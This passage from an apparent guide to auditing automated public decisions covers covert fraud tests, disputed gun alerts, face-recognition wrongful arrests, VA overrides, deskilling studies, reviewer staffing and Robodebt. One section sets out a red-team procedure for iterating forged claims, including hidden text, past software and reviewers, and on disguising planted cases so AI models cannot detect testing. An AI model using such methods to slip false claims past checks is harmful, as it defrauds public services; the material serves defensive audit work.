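| 2016 | 15 | All approved at first; 3 policies never started because the first payment did not go through |
| Late 2024 | 4 | All received subsidised cover |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 approved at first; 18 still covered in September |

GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) puts the subsidies for the 18 at over $10,000 a month. The 2025 results are preliminary. Congressional committees requested the work, and GAO followed the investigation standards that federal inspectors general use. In a related July report, GAO (2026) made two recommendations, and the health department agreed with both.

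Some of these approvals may have been correct, because the law requires marketplaces to grant cover while they resolve a mismatch in an applicant's details. For the late 2024 applications, the deadlines for submitting documents fell after the cover had ended.

In one 2024 case, the marketplace wrote that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none. In the tests for 2016, three applicants ignored every request for documents and two kept their coverage, according to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016). Officials suggested that extended deadlines could explain some of the outcomes.

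The most useful cases for an auditor are the two that went through insurance brokers in 2024, because they exposed a failure that a test of the software alone would have missed. Both applicants had Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and the brokers' software correctly flagged them. The brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre, without the applicants on the line, and got the applications through.

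GAO warns that the results of its covert tests do not apply to enrollees in general. They show that a false application can succeed, but not how many do. GAO separately searched the enrolment data for signs of the scale of the problem. In 2023, one Social Security number had over 26,000 days of subsidised cover across more than 125 policies. GAO notes that identity theft, invented identities and typing errors can all produce such a pattern.

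These tests also checked only for wrongful grants. Adding invented applicants who qualify but have several jobs or no printed payslips would show whether the same checks turn honest people away.

After the 2016 tests, GAO kept the invented identities secret, and officials said they could not fully research what had gone wrong. An agency that runs its own tests can avoid this by retiring each identity afterwards and handing over the complete file.

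### Getting a false case past both

In the third procedure, testers who know how the service works keep changing a false claim until it gets through or they reach an agreed number of attempts.

1. The authorising body lists the permitted methods. It might allow forged payslips and hidden text, but not bribery or access to a real claimant's account.
2. Testers try variations on an isolated copy of the software until it accepts a false claim. They can change one fact at a time, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model.
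3. They submit the successful versions to the live service with payment blocked, and reviewers judge them as usual.
4. When a reviewer rejects a claim, the testers find out what gave it away, change that detail and try again.
5. When a claim passes both, the testers stop using that method and tell the service director the same day, because a real fraudster may already know it.
6. After the repair, they repeat the successful attempt and try several close variations.

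The testers are looking for faults that the software and its reviewers share. For example, a payslip that does not say it covers four weeks might fool both, and asking for bank statements would fix the problem better than telling reviewers to be more careful. Because the testers deliberately look for the hardest cases, their results do not give a catch rate. If the fortieth attempt succeeds, the agency has found a weakness, but it cannot conclude that one false claim in forty gets through.

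### Making test cases look real

Planted cases have to resemble real ones because reviewers and some AI models can detect when they are being tested. Obvious giveaways include the surname "Test", consecutive case numbers and 20 applications within a minute. Less obvious ones include scans without creases and image files that all came from the same device on the same day.

The safest starting point is a closed case with new identifying details and one changed fact, because it keeps the flaws of a real file, such as crooked photographs and missing pages. Testers should submit it through the normal channel, at a normal hour, to the same version of the model that handles real claims. They should keep the code that marks it as a test in a separate list that neither the model nor the reviewers can access.

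Before the test, someone who did not prepare the planted cases can try to tell them apart from real ones. If this person is shown 40 pairs, each with one planted and one real case, guessing would identify about 20 planted cases, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A score that high means the cases need more work. A low score is less conclusive when the test covers an AI system, because the system may detect patterns in the files that a person cannot see. Testers should therefore also compare the planted cases' file formats, dates and arrival times with those of real claims.

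## Making a disagreement change the outcome

When a reviewer finds an error in a real case, unlike a planted one, someone still has to stop the refusal letter, the payment or the police car, and often that person is not the reviewer. The agency should decide in advance who is told about a disagreement and who can act on it.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged him. The timeline comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*. The first entry and the dispatch time come from a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

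| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's own staff look at the image and approve the alert |
| 7:04 | The system sends the alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers |
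| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the lawsuit, which no court has yet decided, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

The second human check produced the right answer eleven minutes before the principal acted, but the correction was first missed on her phone. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that she had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation.

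The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, bypassing the safety staff who had cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and principals receive them only "for awareness purposes", but nothing prevented her from reporting a cancelled one. The official timeline does not mention anyone checking the alert's status after her report. Ten police employees had received the original notification, yet the precinct still sent a patrol. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and did not review it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

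The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year. Training alone is a weak remedy because fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts have required a call to the police. Principals see a long run of false alarms, and one of them may eventually misread an alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its *Omnilert* page that cancellations be recorded automatically in the dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before they send officers. These changes would have helped whoever passed on the old image.

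Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is right if someone is only looking again at the same image. If the principal had looked out of the window and seen a gun, she would have needed to call the police at once. An agency should let staff reopen a cancelled alert if they have new evidence, and require anyone relying on the old evidence to speak to the people who cancelled it.

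### A model rule

The rule below is an example for a housing office that decides 10,000 claims a month. Each month, officials re-decide a random sample of 300 finished claims without seeing the original decisions. A serious error means wrongly granting or refusing the whole supplement, and the office has decided to tolerate such errors in 1% of claims.

| Event | Who hears about it | What they may do | Deadline |
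|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer disagrees with the software | The arbitrator | The reviewer holds the claim until the arbitrator decides | Two working days |
| The arbitrator confirms an error | The claimant, the software team and the head of audit | The claims manager corrects the decision and searches for others with the same cause | Search starts within five working days |
| Three confirmed errors in a month share a cause | The service director and the head of audit | Either one suspends the software for that type of claim | Same day |
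| The monthly sample contains 7 or 8 serious errors | The service director and the head of audit | The audit team draws another 300 claims | Ten working days |
| The monthly sample contains 9 or more | The service director and the head of audit | Either one suspends the software for all claims | Same day |

At the tolerated rate, a sample of 300 contains three serious errors on average. Chance alone would produce nine or more about once in 23 years, so the rule should rarely suspend software that is working normally. If the rate rose to 4%, the chance of a suspension in the first month would be 85%. At 2%, it would be only 15%, which is why seven errors lead to a second sample.

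The last two rows count errors that the arbitrator has confirmed, so an arbitrator who always sides with the software would keep the count at zero. The head of audit should therefore also see the number of disagreements before arbitration. The arbitrator should receive the original evidence and both answers, without knowing which came from the software.

While a claim is pending, the office should choose the outcome that is easier to undo. A month's supplement of 150 is easier to recover than a lost tenancy, so the office would pay the supplement. A school may not be able to wait for a final answer, but the dispatcher can tell officers on their way that software raised the alert and whether a person has confirmed it.

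Stopping the software should be easier than restarting it. Either the director or the head of audit can suspend it, but both should have to agree before it runs again. Before then, someone should also have repaired the fault and a check of a new sample should have found no errors. The director shouldn't decide alone to restart the software because there may be pressure to clear a backlog. Suspension requires enough staff to decide all 10,000 claims a month without the software.

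The office also has to correct decisions it has already made. If the scanner misreads payslips from one employer, staff should use the stored inputs to find every claim with a payslip from that employer, reopen them all without waiting for appeals, and stop collecting any related debts. They should then re-decide a random sample of 59 claims with payslips from other employers. If they find no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 5% of those claims. If they find the same fault, the search was too narrow.

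### Face matches and corroboration

A match from face recognition software can give police a lead, but they need other evidence before they arrest anyone. Detroit adopted detailed rules on this in a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested in 2020 for a theft he did not commit. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or put the matched person in a photo lineup unless they already have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

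The lineup rule matters because the software and the lineup share a cause of error, so a witness who picks the same person as the software does not provide the independent confirmation they seem to. The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so when it is wrong, it tends to find an innocent lookalike. The police then surround his photograph with photographs of people who resemble him rather than the culprit, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

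Reason reports that software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. The only other investigative step Reason identified was a photo lineup shown to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2026. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided the matter, but a rule like Detroit's would have required other evidence before the lineup.

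A match score measures how alike two images are, not how likely the person is to be guilty. Searching millions of photographs, or scanning a crowd with a camera, can pick out several innocent people for every culprit.

In another case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who used fake identity cards to steal from banks. Software matched the photograph on one card to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to her September 2026 lawsuit, described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police obtained a warrant anyway, and Lipps spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December 2025.

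Fargo's officers also mistakenly thought the software had analysed the banks' security footage, when it had analysed only the card, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article based on ABC News. The police chief at the time later acknowledged that someone's photograph on a fake card does not prove that she used it. A warrant application should therefore name the image that the software compared, list the evidence that does not depend on the match, and disclose whether another force has refused to act on the match. A judge who had seen West Fargo's refusal could have asked for the bank records that eventually placed Lipps in Tennessee.

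Written policies against relying on a face recognition match alone have not been enough. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to the complaint, West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both had such a policy. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, alleges in his own lawsuit that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had one too. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.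 The ruling does not settle what the detective did, but it gives other officers a reason to look for corroboration, since they could be held personally liable.

Corroboration should also include a search for evidence that would clear the suspect. In Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that officers "built a case to confirm" a facial recognition match instead of testing it. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the scene, and the culprit was supposedly a regular customer there. A prosecutor could refuse to request a warrant until someone outside the investigation has checked where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

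Reason reported in June 2026 that the ACLU had identified at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019 that followed face matches. By September, an expert quoted by Attack of the Fanboy put the number at 16 or more. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed a match, and an ACLU lawyer says police sometimes deliberately leave their use of the software out of their notes.

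### When the override is wrong

A reviewer can also overrule software that was right. The US Department of Veterans Affairs rates disability claims with the help of rule-based software, not AI. The software warns staff about possible conflicts with the rules and suggests some results, and staff can override both. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides*, a May 2026 report by the department's inspector general, estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. About 9,900 of them, or 19%, were unwarranted or poorly justified (90% confidence interval 14% to 25%). Roughly 5,200 of those overrides were wrong, and in the other 4,700 only the written reason was inadequate.

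| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Number sampled | Estimated share unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that rules limit a repeat medical examination | 660 | 137 | 73% |
| A warning about rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 18% |
| A prompt to consider extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| A suggested disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
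| A suggested start date for benefits | 160 | 12 | None found |

If following a wrong warning does as much harm as ignoring a right one, overrides help overall when more than half of them are correct. By that standard, staff should have followed the examination warnings more often. They were right to override most of the warnings about double ratings, so telling everyone to override less would have made those decisions worse.

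The "none found" rows do not rule out a substantial number of errors. Even with ten correct overrides out of ten, the error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which would mean almost 3,000 wrong overrides of the housebound prompt.

The inspector general traced $67,200 in avoidable payments to 12 of the sampled overrides. In one, a veteran's temporary 100% rating should have fallen to 10% after six months, but a claims processor extended it and ordered another examination. The VA overpaid about $16,000 as a result. Unnecessary examinations can also cost veterans money and force some of them to relive traumatic events.

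In January 2018, the VA gave quality teams the job of reviewing overrides. It removed the review procedures in February 2019, after finding that the lists of overrides were awkward to use and most overrides were correct. It dropped the duty itself in July 2020. One regional office reported more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. Staff still had to give a reason for every override, but no published guidance explained what a valid reason should contain. The VA accepted the inspector general's findings and plans to restore regular reviews with individual feedback by the end of 2026.

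Poland's job centres also required counsellors to give a reason for each override, which probably discouraged overrides. Reviewing only overrides would discourage them further, because an official could avoid scrutiny by always agreeing with the software. An agency should mix a random sample of overrides with a random sample of accepted outputs, and have reviewers decide each case again without knowing which sample it came from. The overrides would show how often officials reject a correct output, and the accepted outputs would show how often they accept a wrong one.

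### Appeals as a check

An appeal lets the person with the strongest reason to look for an error report it, but appeals can miss most errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 wrongful denials and 1,000 wrongful grants. If 200 of the people wrongly denied appeal and 140 win, appeals have caught 14% of the wrongful denials and none of the wrongful grants. If a publicity campaign then doubles the number of appeals, the agency may see 280 succeed even though its software is no worse.

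Appeals reveal wrongful grants mainly when someone other than the recipient ends up paying for them. In American unemployment insurance, for example, an employer can contest a former worker's claim and has a reason to, because successful claims can raise the employer's taxes. When a housing office pays a tenant by mistake, no one is in a comparable position to contest the payment.

A rise in errors found on appeal is hard to interpret, as veterans' claims show. KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, into a VA tool called Automated Decision Support. Introduced in December 2021, the tool collects medical records, searches them for keywords, writes a summary and may order an examination. A human rater then uses the summary when deciding the claim. The VA counted more than 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in 2026.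 Over that period, the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%.

The VA says there is "no evidence" that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary attributes the increase to appeals, because the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. If appeals also quadrupled from 2021 and errors per appeal stayed the same, the error count would have risen to about 264,000. That would explain most of the increase, but not the remaining 65,000 or so errors or why reviewers returned a larger share of decisions.

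Some evidence suggests that the tool contributed to the errors. Employees at regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that it often misses details. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service records. But the VA's statistics do not separate human errors from automated ones. The mix of claims may also have changed after the PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances, and veterans or their lawyers may have become better at choosing which decisions to appeal. The timing makes the tool a plausible cause of some of the errors, but does not show how many.

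A senior VA official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was improving. She cited a sample of approvals and denials in which staff had decided almost 94% of the individual conditions correctly, against a target of 96%. Such a sample is a better measure than appeals because it includes people who never appealed. It can still miss errors caused by missing records if the reviewers rely on the records the tool collected, since nothing in the file would show that a record is missing.

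The VA could investigate the cause by having people gather evidence for a random share of claims without the tool, then asking independent reviewers to search for missing records in both groups. It should do so soon because, according to KSL, the department wants to use the tool on nine in ten claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few for comparison.

A successful appeal may change only one person's case. In Australia's automated Robodebt scheme, tribunals ruled against individual debts, but the agency kept using the same method. An agency should treat each successful appeal like an error found by its own reviewers and search for other cases affected by the same cause.

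### Contractors who earn money from refusals

Payment terms can discourage a contractor from correcting its own errors. On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, launched WISeR in six states. Under this programme, contractors use AI to help screen certain treatments that doctors have ordered, either before the patient receives them or before Medicare pays. In an opinion piece in The Contrarian, Steiger objects that Medicare pays the contractors out of the savings from their denials.

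Suppose a contractor keeps 10% of the price of each treatment it refuses. It earns $500 by refusing a $5,000 treatment and nothing by approving it. If it wrongly refuses 100 such treatments, and eight of the ten patients who appeal win, it still earns $46,000 from the other 92. Quality conditions in the contract could reduce that reward, so an auditor should begin with the payment formula.

When Medicare announced the programme, it said licensed clinicians would make the final decision on refusals. If those clinicians work for the contractor, its financial interest can influence both the software's settings and the clinicians who check the software's answers. An independent check needs clinicians whose pay does not depend on the result.

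Medicare could have such clinicians re-decide a random 5% of refusals and fine the contractor for each wrong one. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $10,000, because the contractor earns $500 from every wrong refusal and the sample includes only one in twenty. A flat fee for each decision would remove the reward for refusing, though it might encourage the contractor to hurry. With either method, Medicare should also sample approvals, because a contractor fined only for wrong refusals could protect itself by approving everything.

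## Keeping staff able to decide without the machine

An agency can only suspend faulty software, or re-decide a sample of its cases, if it has officials who can do the work without it. It can lose that ability even if nobody abolishes the check. Experienced reviewers get out of practice, and new ones learn the job from the software's answers and never do it unaided. The time for each case can also shrink. If 14 reviewers handle 1,000 cases a week at 25 minutes each, and the caseload grows by 10% a year, the same number of reviewers will have less than 16 minutes per case after five years, even though the written procedure hasn't changed.

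An auditor has to tell these causes apart, because practice does not help a reviewer who is short of time. Telling them apart can be hard, as the best-known study of lost skill shows.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI ran only on certain days, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

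| | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI arrived | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 39 more of the 648 patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

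Haste might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. If haste was the cause, the doctors needed more time rather than more practice.

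The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully account for the new arrivals from the waiting lists. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

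Even with AI, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided before it arrived. That difference could be chance. Haste or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Or the doctors may have become worse at finding growths, with the AI making up for about half of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a loss of effort more than of ability. They call the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

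### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

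For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding such a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The studies used different measures, but the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate.

Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A benefit office is closer to the Polish arrangement if its officials use the software for most claims and decide a few again without it.

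A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there over three years and found no decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without the AI. Doctors who were good at this before the AI arrived improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that the AI's developers were on the research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

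On this evidence, experienced doctors probably do not lose the skill for good, but they may perform worse without AI during the months when they normally have it. An agency that relies on unaided review should measure whether its own staff have the same problem.

### Pilots without the flight computer

Aviation researchers have studied skill loss for longer, mostly with conventional automation rather than AI. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but were much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

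Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. When the pilots flew an arrival by hand along a route already in the flight computer, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet. When they also had to navigate without that computer, they missed 5 of 32, by an average of 4,686 feet.

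Eleven of the 16 pilots said they sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but none practised the older method of navigation. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without its guidance. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out problems, although a real copilot would. Proposals for one-pilot flight would remove that help.

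In a benefit office, copying a wage from a payslip into a calculation might be the equivalent of handling the controls. Noticing that a letter is missing, or that an unusual rule applies, is closer to the mental tasks the pilots found difficult. If the comparison holds, a reviewer could seem competent on simple claims long after she had become unreliable on hard ones.

### Staff who never learned the task

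*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

New staff who rely on the machine may never learn to decide without it. Lenharo also reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment covered only one task and tested the engineers straight afterwards, so it cannot show what they would have learned over a year.

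Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI may do better than that. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors once they were working independently and found better results among those who had trained with AI, though six is too few to settle the matter. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so we can infer little from their results about people who use AI from the first day.

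The kind of help the software gives may explain the difference. A marker on a bowel image shows a trainee where to look, and she can then see the polyp for herself. Software that produces finished code or decides a claim can let a beginner skip the reasoning altogether. A benefit office could have new officials decide claims from the papers before seeing the software's answer, so that they get feedback on their own reasoning.

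### How many reviewers a check needs

Skilled reviewers still need enough time. The number of people an agency needs is

*reviewers = decisions × share re-decided × minutes per case ÷ (60 × review hours per person)*

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a week and has reviewers decide 10% of them again without seeing the machine's answer. At 25 minutes each, those 1,000 cases take about 417 hours. If each reviewer has 30 hours a week for this work, the agency needs 14 reviewers.

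If the budget covers only five reviewers, they have 9,000 minutes a week in total. They can spend 9 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, or keep the 25 minutes and re-decide 360 cases, 3.6% of the total. The table compares these choices, assuming that 5% of the software's decisions are wrong and that reviewers recognise 80% of the errors when they spend 25 minutes on a case but only 30% when they spend 9.

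| Plan | Cases a week | Minutes per case | Wrong decisions in the sample | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 reviewers | 1,000 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| 5 reviewers, same share | 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 5 reviewers, same time | 360 | 25 | 18 | 14 | 4% |

The two cheaper plans find about the same number of errors, but the hurried one makes the software look much better than it is. A manager comparing reports from before and after the cut would see the error rate fall from 4% to 1.5% and might conclude that the agency could cut the check again.

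If the main purpose is to estimate how often the software is wrong, the agency should therefore keep the 25 minutes and review fewer cases. The reviewers would still have a 94% chance of finding at least one error in a week if only 1% of all decisions were wrong. Compared with the full plan, the smaller sample does worse on rare groups of claimants and leaves more individual errors uncorrected.

Fourteen reviewers would have no spare time. If 8% of the re-decided cases need half an hour of arbitration each, that adds 40 hours a week. If each reviewer also spends two of the 30 hours on training, the work needs 17 people, before any allowance for sickness or holidays.

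### The dispute over veterans' claims

An argument about American veterans' benefits does not address time per case. At a House subcommittee hearing in July 2026, Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said the shortage "cannot be solved by letting the computer do the work".

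Both could be right, because Orifici's statement covers who decides a claim but not how long that person has or whether they look beyond what the software gives them. Automation may save some time, so the loss of 2,700 examiners does not prove that the rest have less time per claim. But Budzinski said the tools often produce incorrect information and slow the work down, while the VA punishes employees who miss their production targets. If so, examiners have a reason to accept output they should check. The VA could answer her by publishing the examiner hours spent per decided claim for each quarter since January 2025 and the share of planted errors that examiners catch.

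FedScoop reported that about 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were still waiting for evidence. If software gathers that evidence, examiners still practise weighing a file but get less practice at noticing what is missing from it. An April report by the VA's inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters that left out favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. These came from the pension service, so they do not contradict Orifici's statement about disability claims, but an examiner would have to notice omissions of this kind.

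### Ways to keep the skill

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The usual remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

An agency can have staff decide a fixed share of cases unaided. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. Doctors at the Japanese hospital also worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not fall. Neither study compared different shares, so they don't show how large a share would be enough.

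Rotation would give more officials practice. In the staffing example, 14 permanent reviewers would do all the unaided work. If 140 officials took turns instead, each would spend one week in ten on blind review. The nine-week gap between turns is well short of the four months after which the pilots in the 1971 experiment had got worse. However, occasional reviewers may be slower or less accurate than permanent ones, and none of the studies of doctors or pilots tested rotation.

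Regular drills with the system off have the most official support. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduling work or simulation without AI and separately recording how well doctors do with and without it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants every pilot to be "fully capable" of flying by hand. Its non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. A separate FAA safety alert (2022) recommends reinforcing manual flying in training and proficiency checks. Some practice is compulsory. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity.

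These are recommendations and rules, and they don't show whether drills work. But Casner and colleagues' results suggest what drills should include, since practice with the autopilot off did not prepare pilots to navigate without the computer. An office should have its staff practise looking for missing documents, consulting the law and issuing a payment by hand. They should also practise choosing which claims to decide first, because the 14 reviewers alone could handle only a tenth of the 10,000 cases a week. Deciding them all, at 25 minutes each, would take 139 people.

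Training on planted errors is the closest thing to a tested remedy, although the airport screeners' scores may have risen partly because they grew familiar with the images. Training about automation bias did not help the simulated flight crews notice problems that the automation missed, so the planted errors should include cases where the software overlooks something as well as cases where it gives a wrong answer.

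The office can use the same planted cases to test whether its remedies work. It would need about 290 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. For 14 reviewers, that is about 21 each, or less than one a week over six months. If the catch rate falls, the office can give some reviewers, chosen at random, as much time as they want for the next set. If those reviewers catch the errors, the office needs more reviewers or fewer cases, but if they still miss them, the reviewers need practice.

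## Benefit agencies that removed the human check

Some agencies have removed the human check on purpose. Australia did so in its Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. Michigan let software find unemployed people guilty of fraud. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has let software grant benefits to veterans' survivors with no official involved, which has done much less harm because most of those survivors qualified. All three systems relied mainly on fixed rules, not on AI that had learned from past cases.

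### How averaging created false debts

In Australia, the benefit a person can receive depends on what she earns each fortnight. The tax office's figure was the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

A hypothetical student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then studies for sixteen. While studying, she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which is reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She accurately reports no earnings and receives the full A$500 she is entitled to.

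The software divides her annual income of A$13,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$500 every fortnight. On that assumption, her benefit should have been only A$300 a fortnight, so she seems to owe A$200 for each of the sixteen fortnights, or A$3,200. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$3,520.

The employer's figure and the student's reports were both accurate. The error came from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme writes in Austaxpolicy that students are particularly unlikely to do so, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

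### What Australian officers used to check

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. They checked the file and contacted the person, and if that did not explain the difference, they required the employer to supply exact pay details. The royal commission describes these steps in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

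Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the person disproved it, and stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers. It asked people to explain discrepancies from about five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If someone did not reply or only confirmed the annual total, the software averaged that total.

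The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Those savings depended on doing without officers. The department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its officers had previously completed in a year. It had already investigated the most suspicious discrepancies, so the remaining ones were less likely to be real debts.

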